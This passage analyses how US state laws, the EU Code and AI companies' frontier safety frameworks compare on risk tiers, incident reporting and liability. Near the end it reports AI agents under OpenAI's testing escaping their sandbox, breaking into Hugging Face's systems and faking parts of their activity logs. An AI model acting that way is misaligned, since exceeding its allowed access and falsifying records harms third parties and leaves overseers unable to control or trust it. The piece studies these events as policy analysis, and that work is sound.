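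The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with getting several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to narrow or roll back their laws. It did not stop California, New York or Illinois. Colorado's law concerned discrimination by AI systems, so it is weak evidence about safety policies, but it shows how federal pressure can work. The conservative blogger lockestep1776 recounts in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* that xAI sued to block the law in April 2026 and that the Justice Department joined the case. Three weeks later the governor signed a replacement without the duty of care and risk assessments. In July, after the original law had been replaced, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement declaring that existing federal law displaced it.

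The blogger wants a single national standard but thinks only Congress is entitled to set one. Many Republican officials oppose even a standard set by Congress. Attorneys general from 36 states opposed preemption in November 2025, and 203 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, signed a letter against the main federal draft in June 2026.

### The bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had neither passed a preemption law nor imposed federal duties on frontier developers. *United States*, a late-November overview by the lawyer Tam, mentions several bipartisan proposals, including requirements for audits, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems, and notes that none is law. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act is one of the pending bills. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

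A national rule could also be much more burdensome than the state laws it replaced. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about their models before deployment. According to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a critical account in a libertarian magazine, the department could nationalise the technology if it judged certain dangers likely enough.

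The November elections made a law that only removes state rules much less likely. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Before the elections, the Institute for Law & AI calculated that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators, and so would have to offer them something in return. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, so Republicans would now need sixteen of them.

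Democrats can't easily impose duties either, because Trump opposes binding AI regulation and can veto it. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would therefore need at least eleven Republican senators and, with the 250 House seats Wiblin gives them, up to 40 Republican representatives. The state laws will stay in force until one side gives way or a court strikes them down.

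Wiblin, who favours stronger regulation, expects narrower measures to do better. One would require companies to secure their model weights against theft by the Chinese government before they train more powerful models. Protecting weights was also the promise that companies could show the least evidence of keeping in 2024. People on both sides of the preemption debate could support this requirement.

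## How far a policy may differ from the law and from rival policies

All four approaches leave AI companies some freedom to write different policies. People who value this freedom expect companies to try different methods and copy the ones that work. Others expect policies to get weaker, because a strict policy is more likely than a vague one to delay a release.

### Separate documents for the law and for the company

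Anthropic separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones in December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. It said its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to set out what it thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

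OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the new document applies its relevant parts to OpenAI's legal obligations.

The voluntary policies and the compliance frameworks define a catastrophe differently. The definition in OpenAI's compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. SB 53's definition is similar but also counts serious injuries. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as "existential threats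 or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and leaves the statutory definitions to the company's compliance documents. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would therefore be a catastrophe under SB 53 but not under either voluntary policy.

The voluntary policies cover more models, however. The Frontier Governance Framework applies only to models that SB 53 or the EU AI Act covers, which mostly means models trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on these legal thresholds, and Anthropic promises in its policy to write risk reports that cover every model it offers to the public. If OpenAI trained a model with 10²⁴ operations that was very good at designing pathogens, the Preparedness Framework could apply, but the Frontier Governance Framework probably wouldn't unless the EU's AI Office decided to treat the model as a systemic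 risk.

In a June 2026 proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommends that legislators adopt a definition in line with SB 53's rather than the company's own, together with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. The choice of definition is sensible, since a prosecutor could count 50 deaths but would struggle to prove a "fundamental destabilization".

California can fine OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, because OpenAI has designated that document as its framework under SB 53. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is much harder to enforce, though OpenAI could still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements by falsely claiming to have kept it. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on how OpenAI decides on releases. A lawyer could argue that this reference makes the appendix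 binding too, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

OpenAI wrote a third document, a Safety and Security Framework, for the EU Code. The Frontier Governance Framework is its public summary. If something is missing from the summary, outsiders can't tell whether it is also missing from the full text.

The best argument for keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the one the law requires is that a company can be more ambitious in a document that nobody can fine it for breaking. But the separation also means the voluntary policy isn't covered by SB 53's rule that a company must publicly justify any material change within 30 days.

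*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 post by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, argues that the separation was unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's apparent decision to keep a single framework. But combining the two doesn't guarantee firm promises. The post also criticises Google's framework for not explaining who can block a release or when the company will bring in outside experts.

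### OpenAI's risk tiers

The Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks. For a fourth, harmful manipulation, it has none.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help no better than public resources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Substantial help to small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
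| CBRN | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help that lets people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats | Letting an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Loss of control | Complex tasks, but below expert level; deception only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Work roughly equal to a human expert's; reliably evades detection in many kinds of test | Better than the best experts at most complex projects; monitoring can't rule out that the model is evading control |
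| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

For biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 of the Frontier Governance Framework repeat the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. But the Preparedness Framework, which California mostly can't enforce, also sets when OpenAI must have safeguards in place at each level. The Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce, is vaguer on this point. It doesn't tie particular safeguards to particular tiers, but has a general rule that OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

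The EU Code requires measurable thresholds. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers that way, but they contain no numbers. The invented developer's threshold of one successful break-in out of five would be easier to check than OpenAI's "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for models that improve themselves. It also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risk outside a classified setting, so it builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats.

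### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added two "tracked" levels to its framework for harm that is significant but not severe. They sit below its critical capability levels, which are for severe harm, and cover CBRN weapons and models that might be stealthy enough to undermine human control.

Meta also revised its policy that month. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a section on loss of control, a risk that the company's earlier framework had left out. The Commission was due to start enforcing the AI Act four months later, and the Act also binds companies like Meta that haven't signed the Code. The Act's influence on the new section is plausible but unproven, since Meta attributes the section to the growing autonomy of its models.

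xAI has changed its framework the most. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written for SB 53, covered malicious use and loss of control and announced quantitative thresholds. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, covers the four risks in the EU Code and cites the Code in its footnotes, but gives no numerical thresholds.

In xAI's new text, two consecutive sentences on how the company decides whether to accept a risk match OpenAI's framework from the month before word for word. One commits the company to reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework lists tiers for three of its four risks, but xAI's lists none. Companies do borrow from one another, but xAI seems to have borrowed the sentence without the tiers it refers to. xAI may have given the AI Office more detail than it published.

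### Harmful manipulation

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. The second version, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates to 15 April 2025, dropped persuasion. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), OpenAI then tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and set aside other risks for further research, including nuclear threats but not persuasion.

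OpenAI's published criteria required the risks it tracks to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI didn't explain why the risks it left out failed these criteria.

Three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, the final EU Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks every signatory must assess, and OpenAI signed. Its Frontier Governance Framework therefore covers manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. However, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and, unlike with the other three risks, doesn't yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be.

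OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release deals with many of these risks better than testing it beforehand. The argument has some merit, because an influence operation may consist of thousands of messages that look harmless one at a time, and no test before release can show who will send them to whom. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has started, and a company can't monitor a copy of the model that runs on someone else's computers. A test before release could at least show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one.

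OpenAI's public text lacks the measurable risk tiers that the Code requires for manipulation. That isn't proof of a breach, because the full framework may contain tiers that the public text leaves out. If the full framework lacks them too, OpenAI would have to persuade the Commission that its approach is still adequate.

OpenAI's rivals handle the risk of manipulation in different ways. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a critical capability level for it, which shows that setting one is possible, but not that Google set it correctly. xAI names the risk but, unlike with the other three, has no section on how it addresses it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control, but not manipulation. Anthropic signed the Code, but its announcement of the compliance framework doesn't list manipulation among the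 risks covered.

The Code has probably led OpenAI to put manipulation back on its list of risks and xAI to add it. So far the Code has had less visible effect on what the companies do about manipulation. Legislators can make a company consider a risk it would rather ignore, but they can't supply a good test for it if nobody has agreed on one.

### Reporting a theft of model weights

Incident reporting is a simpler case, because the laws differ but don't contradict each other. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 the hypothetical developer, which has signed the EU Code, discovers that someone has copied its model's weights. Nobody has been harmed.

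Under the Code, such a theft is a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer has five days to report it to the AI Office. The state laws don't require a report for the theft alone. According to METR's summary of California's SB 53, unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. On this point, the New York and Illinois laws differ from California's mainly in their deadlines.

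At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 10 March, the developer learns that the thief has used the model to attack a factory's control system and that two workers have serious burns. The theft is now reportable in all three states as well.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Theft without injury, discovered 1 March | Injury, discovered 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | No report | Within 15 days, by 25 March |
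| RAISE Act | New York's Department of Financial Services | No report | Within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on 13 March |
| SB 315 | Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General | No report | Within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on 13 March |
| EU Code | AI Office | Within 5 days, by 6 March | Within 15 days for serious harm to health, by 25 March |
| 24-hour rule in all three states | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Apparently no report | By 9 a.m. on 11 March, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

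If one of the workers had died, the Code would allow ten days instead of 15. If the thief had seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, it would allow two days. The developer must also send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must explain the root cause and what the developer has done about it.

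The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights doesn't become one until someone has died or been injured. If the developer had found out on 1 March that the thief was planning to attack the factory, these laws would apparently not have required it to warn anyone, though a responsible company would still have called the police.

An internal deadline of 24 hours from discovery would satisfy all of these rules. A 72-hour deadline would be enough for the theft and the injuries, but too late if more people were in imminent danger or the attack had disrupted critical infrastructure. With a 24-hour deadline, staff also don't have to decide during an emergency whether a danger is imminent. However, early reports will contain less information, and some will turn out to be false alarms.

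The developer has a reason to keep this deadline out of its compliance framework. If it were included, California could seek a fine for a report that arrived after 30 hours, even though the statute allows 15 days. OpenAI and xAI promise in their frameworks only to report within the "required deadlines", and OpenAI keeps its detailed procedures in a separate incident response plan. A company can therefore have a stricter practice than the law requires without giving the state a way to enforce it.

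### What comparisons of the policies have found

METR's review of twelve company policies records which of nine common elements each policy contains but doesn't grade them.

Working at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues graded the policies of the same twelve companies. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each policy on each criterion from 0 to 100 percent. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores. A firm promise earned a higher score than wording such as "we may consider". Each policy's total is a weighted average of its scores.

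| Company | Elements present, of nine (METR) | Score (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

Six policies contain all nine elements, but their scores range from 18 to 34 percent. Policies with the same headings can therefore contain very different commitments. The criteria describe what industries with decades of experience do, and the researchers call them aspirational, so the low scores don't mean that every company failed.

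A policy that combined the best commitments from all twelve would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. This supports the case for letting companies experiment, since together they have developed much better practices than any one of them uses. It also suggests that good practices don't spread easily. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined policy would score 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. Anthropic, for example, scored 75 percent for having a senior executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. The immaturity of AI safety research can't explain this difference, because companies can appoint a risk officer without new research.

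The scores measure what companies have written and may be a poor guide to what they do. A company with strong but unpublished safeguards would get a low score. xAI got credit for promises in its policy, even though it promised to share its test results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. The study also checks whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good, so the invented developer could earn marks for a clear threshold even if that threshold were 99 successful break-ins out of a hundred.

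Rankings also depend on what researchers count. Meta scores one point above Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. G42 came third with a policy that SaferAI helped write, as the study discloses.

Another limitation, more important for the law, is that the two highest scores belong to documents that Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate from their legal commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its compliance framework because they considered the policy more comprehensive, and OpenAI hadn't yet published a compliance framework when METR made its comparison. Anthropic has also revised its policy twice since the version in Stelling and colleagues' study.

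The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on six areas of safety, including governance and technical research as well as their frameworks. Anthropic came first. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, and Mistral came last even though it had signed the whole EU Code. Signing the Code doesn't guarantee a good grade, but the index came out in July, before the Commission had enforcement powers.

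### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Some companies base their standards partly on what their rivals do. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. Google reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if similarly capable models have few safeguards.

This is reasonable for a single company, because an attacker who can't use one model will use another, but it becomes dangerous if every company does it. Suppose three equally capable models have filters that stop 95, 90 and 60 percent of hacking requests. Attackers will choose the third model, so the first two developers can each argue that weakening their own filters to 60 percent would change little. Once they weaken them, the third developer has no reason to improve its own. Stelling and colleagues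 warn that such comparisons could let all companies lower their standards together.

They also describe a case that looks more like weakening a policy than experimenting with one. A draft of xAI's policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final policy, published in August, left out the draft's capability thresholds. The draft wasn't binding, and xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but removing a threshold shortly after a model exceeds it doesn't test anything.

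Useful ideas also seem to spread between companies. Anthropic introduced regular risk reports in February 2026, and in April Meta announced reports that will explain its test results, its reasons for releasing a model and the problems it hasn't solved. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI had hoped that other companies would adopt similar reports, but worried that they would use Anthropic's revision, which loosened some earlier commitments, as an excuse to weaken their own. On balance, GovAI preferred that a company be honest about its limits rather than make promises it wouldn't keep.

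Repeating the SaferAI scoring every year with the same criteria would help to show which tendency is stronger, although it would measure only the written policies. If low-scoring companies caught up while the leaders' scores held steady, policies would be improving through imitation. If the leaders fell towards the median, the critics would have a good case.

A better test would give the same outside experts the same time and access to attack several companies' safeguards. If they needed 200 hours to get around the filters of companies with specific policies and 20 hours for the others, detailed promises would at least correlate with better protection. The promises might not be the cause, because a rich and careful company can afford both. Researchers would also need to test the same company before and after it changed its policy. The audits that Illinois requires from 2028 will help less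 because they are only procedural.

Manipulation would be a good first risk on which to compare the two companies' policies, because Google DeepMind sets a capability level for it and OpenAI relies mostly on monitoring. A useful comparison would require knowing how many influence campaigns each company caught, how long they had been running, and how many others outsiders found first. The AI Office can demand this kind of information from both companies, though the public might never see it.

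## What fills the gaps where the law is silent

SB 53 sets no limit on how much a model may help someone make a biological weapon, and the EU Code doesn't specify how often a filter may fail. A regulator or court judging a company on such a point will usually look at the field's standards, codes and common methods. That works well for bridges and boilers, where practice is based on a long record of accidents, but practice in frontier AI is about three years old, and the companies being judged wrote much of it.

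### How practice enters the law

Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The statute doesn't name any standards or define consensus. The introduction to OpenAI's compliance framework covers the subject in two sentences, which mention ISO 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, frontier safety laws, METR's original proposal for company safety policies and "industry best practices". They don't identify any requirement in these texts that OpenAI follows, so California would struggle to show that the company had ignored one.

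The link is stronger for incident reporting. SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text instead, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to do so. Guidance that isn't binding under federal law could therefore become enforceable under California law, but only against developers that choose to follow it.

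The EU Code requires many measures to be at least "state of the art", meaning at the forefront of research, governance and technology. It distinguishes this from best practice, which means the methods that providers accept as the best available. Suppose a developer's testers attack its filter by hand for two weeks, as all its rivals do, and a university then publishes an automated attack that finds more weaknesses in an hour. The developer couldn't defend its method just by showing that its rivals use it too. It could still argue that the new attack is unproven, and until a harmonised standard exists, the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

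In the United States, a negligence claim doesn't require an AI statute. Someone who has been harmed can sue, and must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm as a result. States can plead negligence too. Florida did in June 2026, in a case against OpenAI about ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

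*The T.J. Hooper*, the 1932 tugboat case, is the standard authority on how much weight courts give industry practice in such a suit. Other tugs had heard the storm warning by radio and taken shelter, but the owner argued that few companies supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand replied that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence.

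Hand later put the test for carelessness into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is required if its burden *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and an attack would do $1 billion of damage. If the filter lowers the yearly chance of an attack by one percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of $10 million and leaving it out is careless, but if it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it prevents just $1 million and the developer may leave it out. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI-assisted attack precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so a jury would probably judge the developer by what other developers do.

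### What the reference documents require

NIST, the US government's standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups 72 desired outcomes under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that a system's remaining risk stays within the organisation's risk tolerance. But the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so two companies could both follow it while one accepted ten times as much risk as the other. A 2024 supplement on generative AI includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons among its twelve risks, but it doesn't set a threshold either.

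ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires the organisation to have an AI policy, assess the risks and impacts of its systems, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An accredited auditor can certify compliance, which makes it fairly easy to check. However, the certificate covers only the management process, and the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the invented developer could be certified with a threshold of 99 successful break-ins out of a hundred.

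OpenAI also aligns its information security with ISO 27001 and related standards. ISO 27001 is more concrete, listing 93 controls such as access restrictions and logging, although a company can omit controls if it justifies doing so. The standard is meant for ordinary organisations, few of which hold anything that a foreign intelligence service would spend millions to steal.

The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports are the nearest thing to a written industry consensus. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The reports discuss how developers can classify risks, define thresholds, test capabilities and choose safeguards. They address these topics more directly than anything from NIST or ISO, but they mostly set out options and leave the choice to each member, so a company would find it hard to violate them.

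METR's *Common Elements* describes companies' safety policies, and METR doesn't present it as a standard. It shows, for example, that nine of twelve policies had capability thresholds. A regulator could use it to ask a company why its policy lacks something most others have, but not to decide whether a threshold is set at the right level.

RAND, an American research institute, wrote the most testable of these documents. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

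| Level | Attackers | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | A hundred experts, backed by a state | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | A thousand experts, backed by a leading cyber power | Years | $1 billion |

A developer that claims to meet RAND's security level 3 can test the claim by hiring ten professionals, giving them the budget and time the level specifies, and seeing whether they can steal the model's weights. If they succeed, the claim is false, though a failed attempt doesn't rule out a weakness they missed. The EU Code's minimum for security describes almost the same attackers as level 3, so it took little more than a year for a think tank's definition to reach a text that regulators use. RAND's levels cover only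 theft, however, and don't address misuse of a model through an ordinary account.

### Where a biological weapons threshold comes from

A developer can base part of its biological threshold on SB 53. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It excludes information already publicly accessible from a source other than an AI model. But the statute doesn't specify how much the assistance has to improve anyone's chance of success, or how likely the harm has to be.

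OpenAI based its decision on the "High" threshold in its own voluntary policy, and no outside body had to agree. In the Seoul commitments, companies had promised to seek input on thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but the decision was still theirs to make.

Other developers used similar wording. These are the thresholds in the December 2025 comparison by METR, some of which the companies have since revised.

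| Company | Who gets help | With what | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining CBRN weapons and using them | "Significantly" |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful", compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Microsoft ("High") | People with, for example, a science education | Developing and delivering a known CBRN threat | "Meaningful uplift" |
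| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Developing a biological weapon | Detailed advice, automation or similar help |
| Magic | A non-expert | Making a viable pandemic agent | Enough to succeed |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios for a CBRN attack | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" |

Microsoft and Magic have alternative thresholds for help to experts, but a court could reasonably conclude from this table that the industry sees serious weapons help for near-beginners as a danger point. The agreement doesn't cover how much help counts, because "significantly" and "meaningful" have no common scale.

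OpenAI's 2021 baseline is fairly strict, since a company that compared each model only with last year's could call every small advance harmless. SB 53 rules out a similar excuse by discounting only information from sources other than AI models, so a developer can't dismiss a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives it too.

Suppose the hypothetical developer defines "meaningful" help as doubling a beginner's chance of success. It recruits 200 volunteers with basic science training and gives them a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one. Of the 100 who can use only the tools of 2021, 10 succeed, compared with 18 of the 100 who also have the model. That is 1.8 times as many, so the developer concludes its model is below the threshold and releases it without extra safeguards.

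The trial's groups were too small to show precisely how much the model helps. A 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 3.7, so the model might be no help at all or might more than triple a beginner's chances. There is also no biological reason to set the threshold at doubling.

California's Attorney General could argue that SB 53 requires thresholds that identify catastrophic risk, and that this one would miss a model able to contribute to more than 50 deaths. The statute's wording gives this argument some support, but no court has tested it. The Attorney General could much more easily act against a developer that had misreported the trial. An Illinois auditor, whose check is only procedural, would have no reason to question the threshold.

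Of these officials, only the AI Office has clear authority to challenge the threshold before anyone is hurt. It could demand the data, point out the wide range of possible results and ask what safety margin the developer had allowed. If the answer was poor, it could order the developer to reduce the risk.

A jury could also find that doubling was too lax a threshold, but only after an attack. The victims would have to show that the attacker used the model and that better safeguards would probably have stopped the attack. If rivals had added safeguards at an increase of 50 percent, the victims' lawyers would have good evidence that a careful developer would have done the same.

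### Judging companies by practice they wrote

Critics object that this is circular. Companies write safety policies, METR and the Frontier Model Forum describe what the policies have in common, and the companies then cite those descriptions as best practice. OpenAI both contributes to this consensus and draws on it. Its older policy is one of the twelve that METR compares, and its compliance framework uses METR's proposal and feedback from the Forum, which OpenAI co-founded. If every company lowered its safeguards, the consensus would weaken too, and each company could still truthfully claim to follow it.

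Companies also influence the statutes. SB 53 became weaker after the tech industry lobbied, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). A company can therefore help keep a rule out of the law and then help write the practice that replaces it.

The usual defense of letting companies write the reference documents is that nobody else knows enough. Someone who has never trained a frontier model would find it hard to design a good test for one. Companies also don't write all of these documents, since RAND and NIST produced theirs independently of any one developer. And a written practice can hurt the companies that write it. Once one company shows that a stronger filter works at a reasonable price, its rivals can no longer claim that one is impractical, much as the few tugs with radios made the rest look careless in The T.J. Hooper.

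The strength of this reply depends partly on whether AI developers are more like doctors or tug owners. American courts have traditionally let doctors set their own standard, so a doctor who followed the profession's custom usually won. One reason is that jurors can't easily judge medical technique, and they can't easily judge AI either. But doctors are licensed and owe their first loyalty to the patient, whereas an AI developer has no such relationship with the people whom an attack might kill. Even for doctors, following custom isn't always enough. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a younger patient a cheap, harmless glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people of her age.

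Industry practice seems a sound source for methods, such as how to run an evaluation or stop a model from hiding what it can do, but it is a poor source for how much risk is acceptable, because engineers have no special authority on how much danger other people should bear. The three legal routes differ in how well they resist the circularity of judging companies by their own practice. "Industry consensus" in SB 53 favours whatever most companies already accept, while the EU's "state of the art" refers to the best methods, including those that no company uses yet. A court applying *The T.J. Hooper* can reject the whole industry's practice, but only after someone sues.

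Like SB 53, negligence law gives companies a reason not to put ambitious safeguards in writing, because a strict policy can become evidence against a company that fails to follow it. As a result, others have fewer published practices to follow.

### An intrusion that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. California's reporting requirement for "critical safety incidents" had been in force for half a year, but a state official said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local).

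Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any one of four things:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
3. loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury"
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

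The first point didn't apply because the agents had entered another company's systems, and nobody had used stolen weights to hurt anyone. The second didn't apply because the harm was nowhere near the scale that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. The third describes the event well, since OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but it requires death or injury, and nobody died or was injured.

The fourth point is less clear. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the exclusion covers OpenAI's evaluation, but by its own account that evaluation measured hacking ability. According to Mission Local, the agents also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI's better argument is that the deception didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the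 first to make that judgement, because the state can't review an incident it doesn't know about.

One model's unreleased status made no difference under SB 53, because the law defines a frontier model by its training compute and its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The EU Code might have led to a different result, since it makes serious cybersecurity breaches reportable even when no one is injured, but OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not cover its unreleased model.

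Industry practice didn't fill the gap in incident reporting either. None of the nine elements that METR found common to AI companies' safety policies is a duty to report incidents. In its compliance framework, OpenAI promises to make the reports that the law requires. In other cases, the company considers whether outside contact is "advisable".

The public learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which detected it, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had carried it out. OpenAI later let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident.

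The public would have learned less from a report under SB 53 than it did from these disclosures. Such reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting in January 2027. But the state would have learned of the incident without relying on OpenAI to disclose it voluntarily.

Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion. He is probably right, because the bill required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. OpenAI could still have argued that the intrusion didn't "demonstrably" increase that risk. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The statute does require a yearly review, but only of the definitions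 that decide which models and developers it covers, not of the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI

On 3 August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman. None of their states has a law like SB 53. They relied instead on general law, writing that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

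The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including material on earlier break-ins and on staff requests for more safeguards. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show it could run them safely.

The request to preserve records has some legal weight, since a company that destroys evidence risks sanctions in a later lawsuit. Stopping the evaluations would be harder to reconcile with other rules, because OpenAI has to test for cyber capabilities under the EU Code and under its own framework, which California can enforce. A company that stopped these tests for long wouldn't know whether its next model had crossed a threshold. Safer test environments, which the letter allows, would address the attorneys general's concern while letting the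 tests continue.

### The amendments OpenAI proposed

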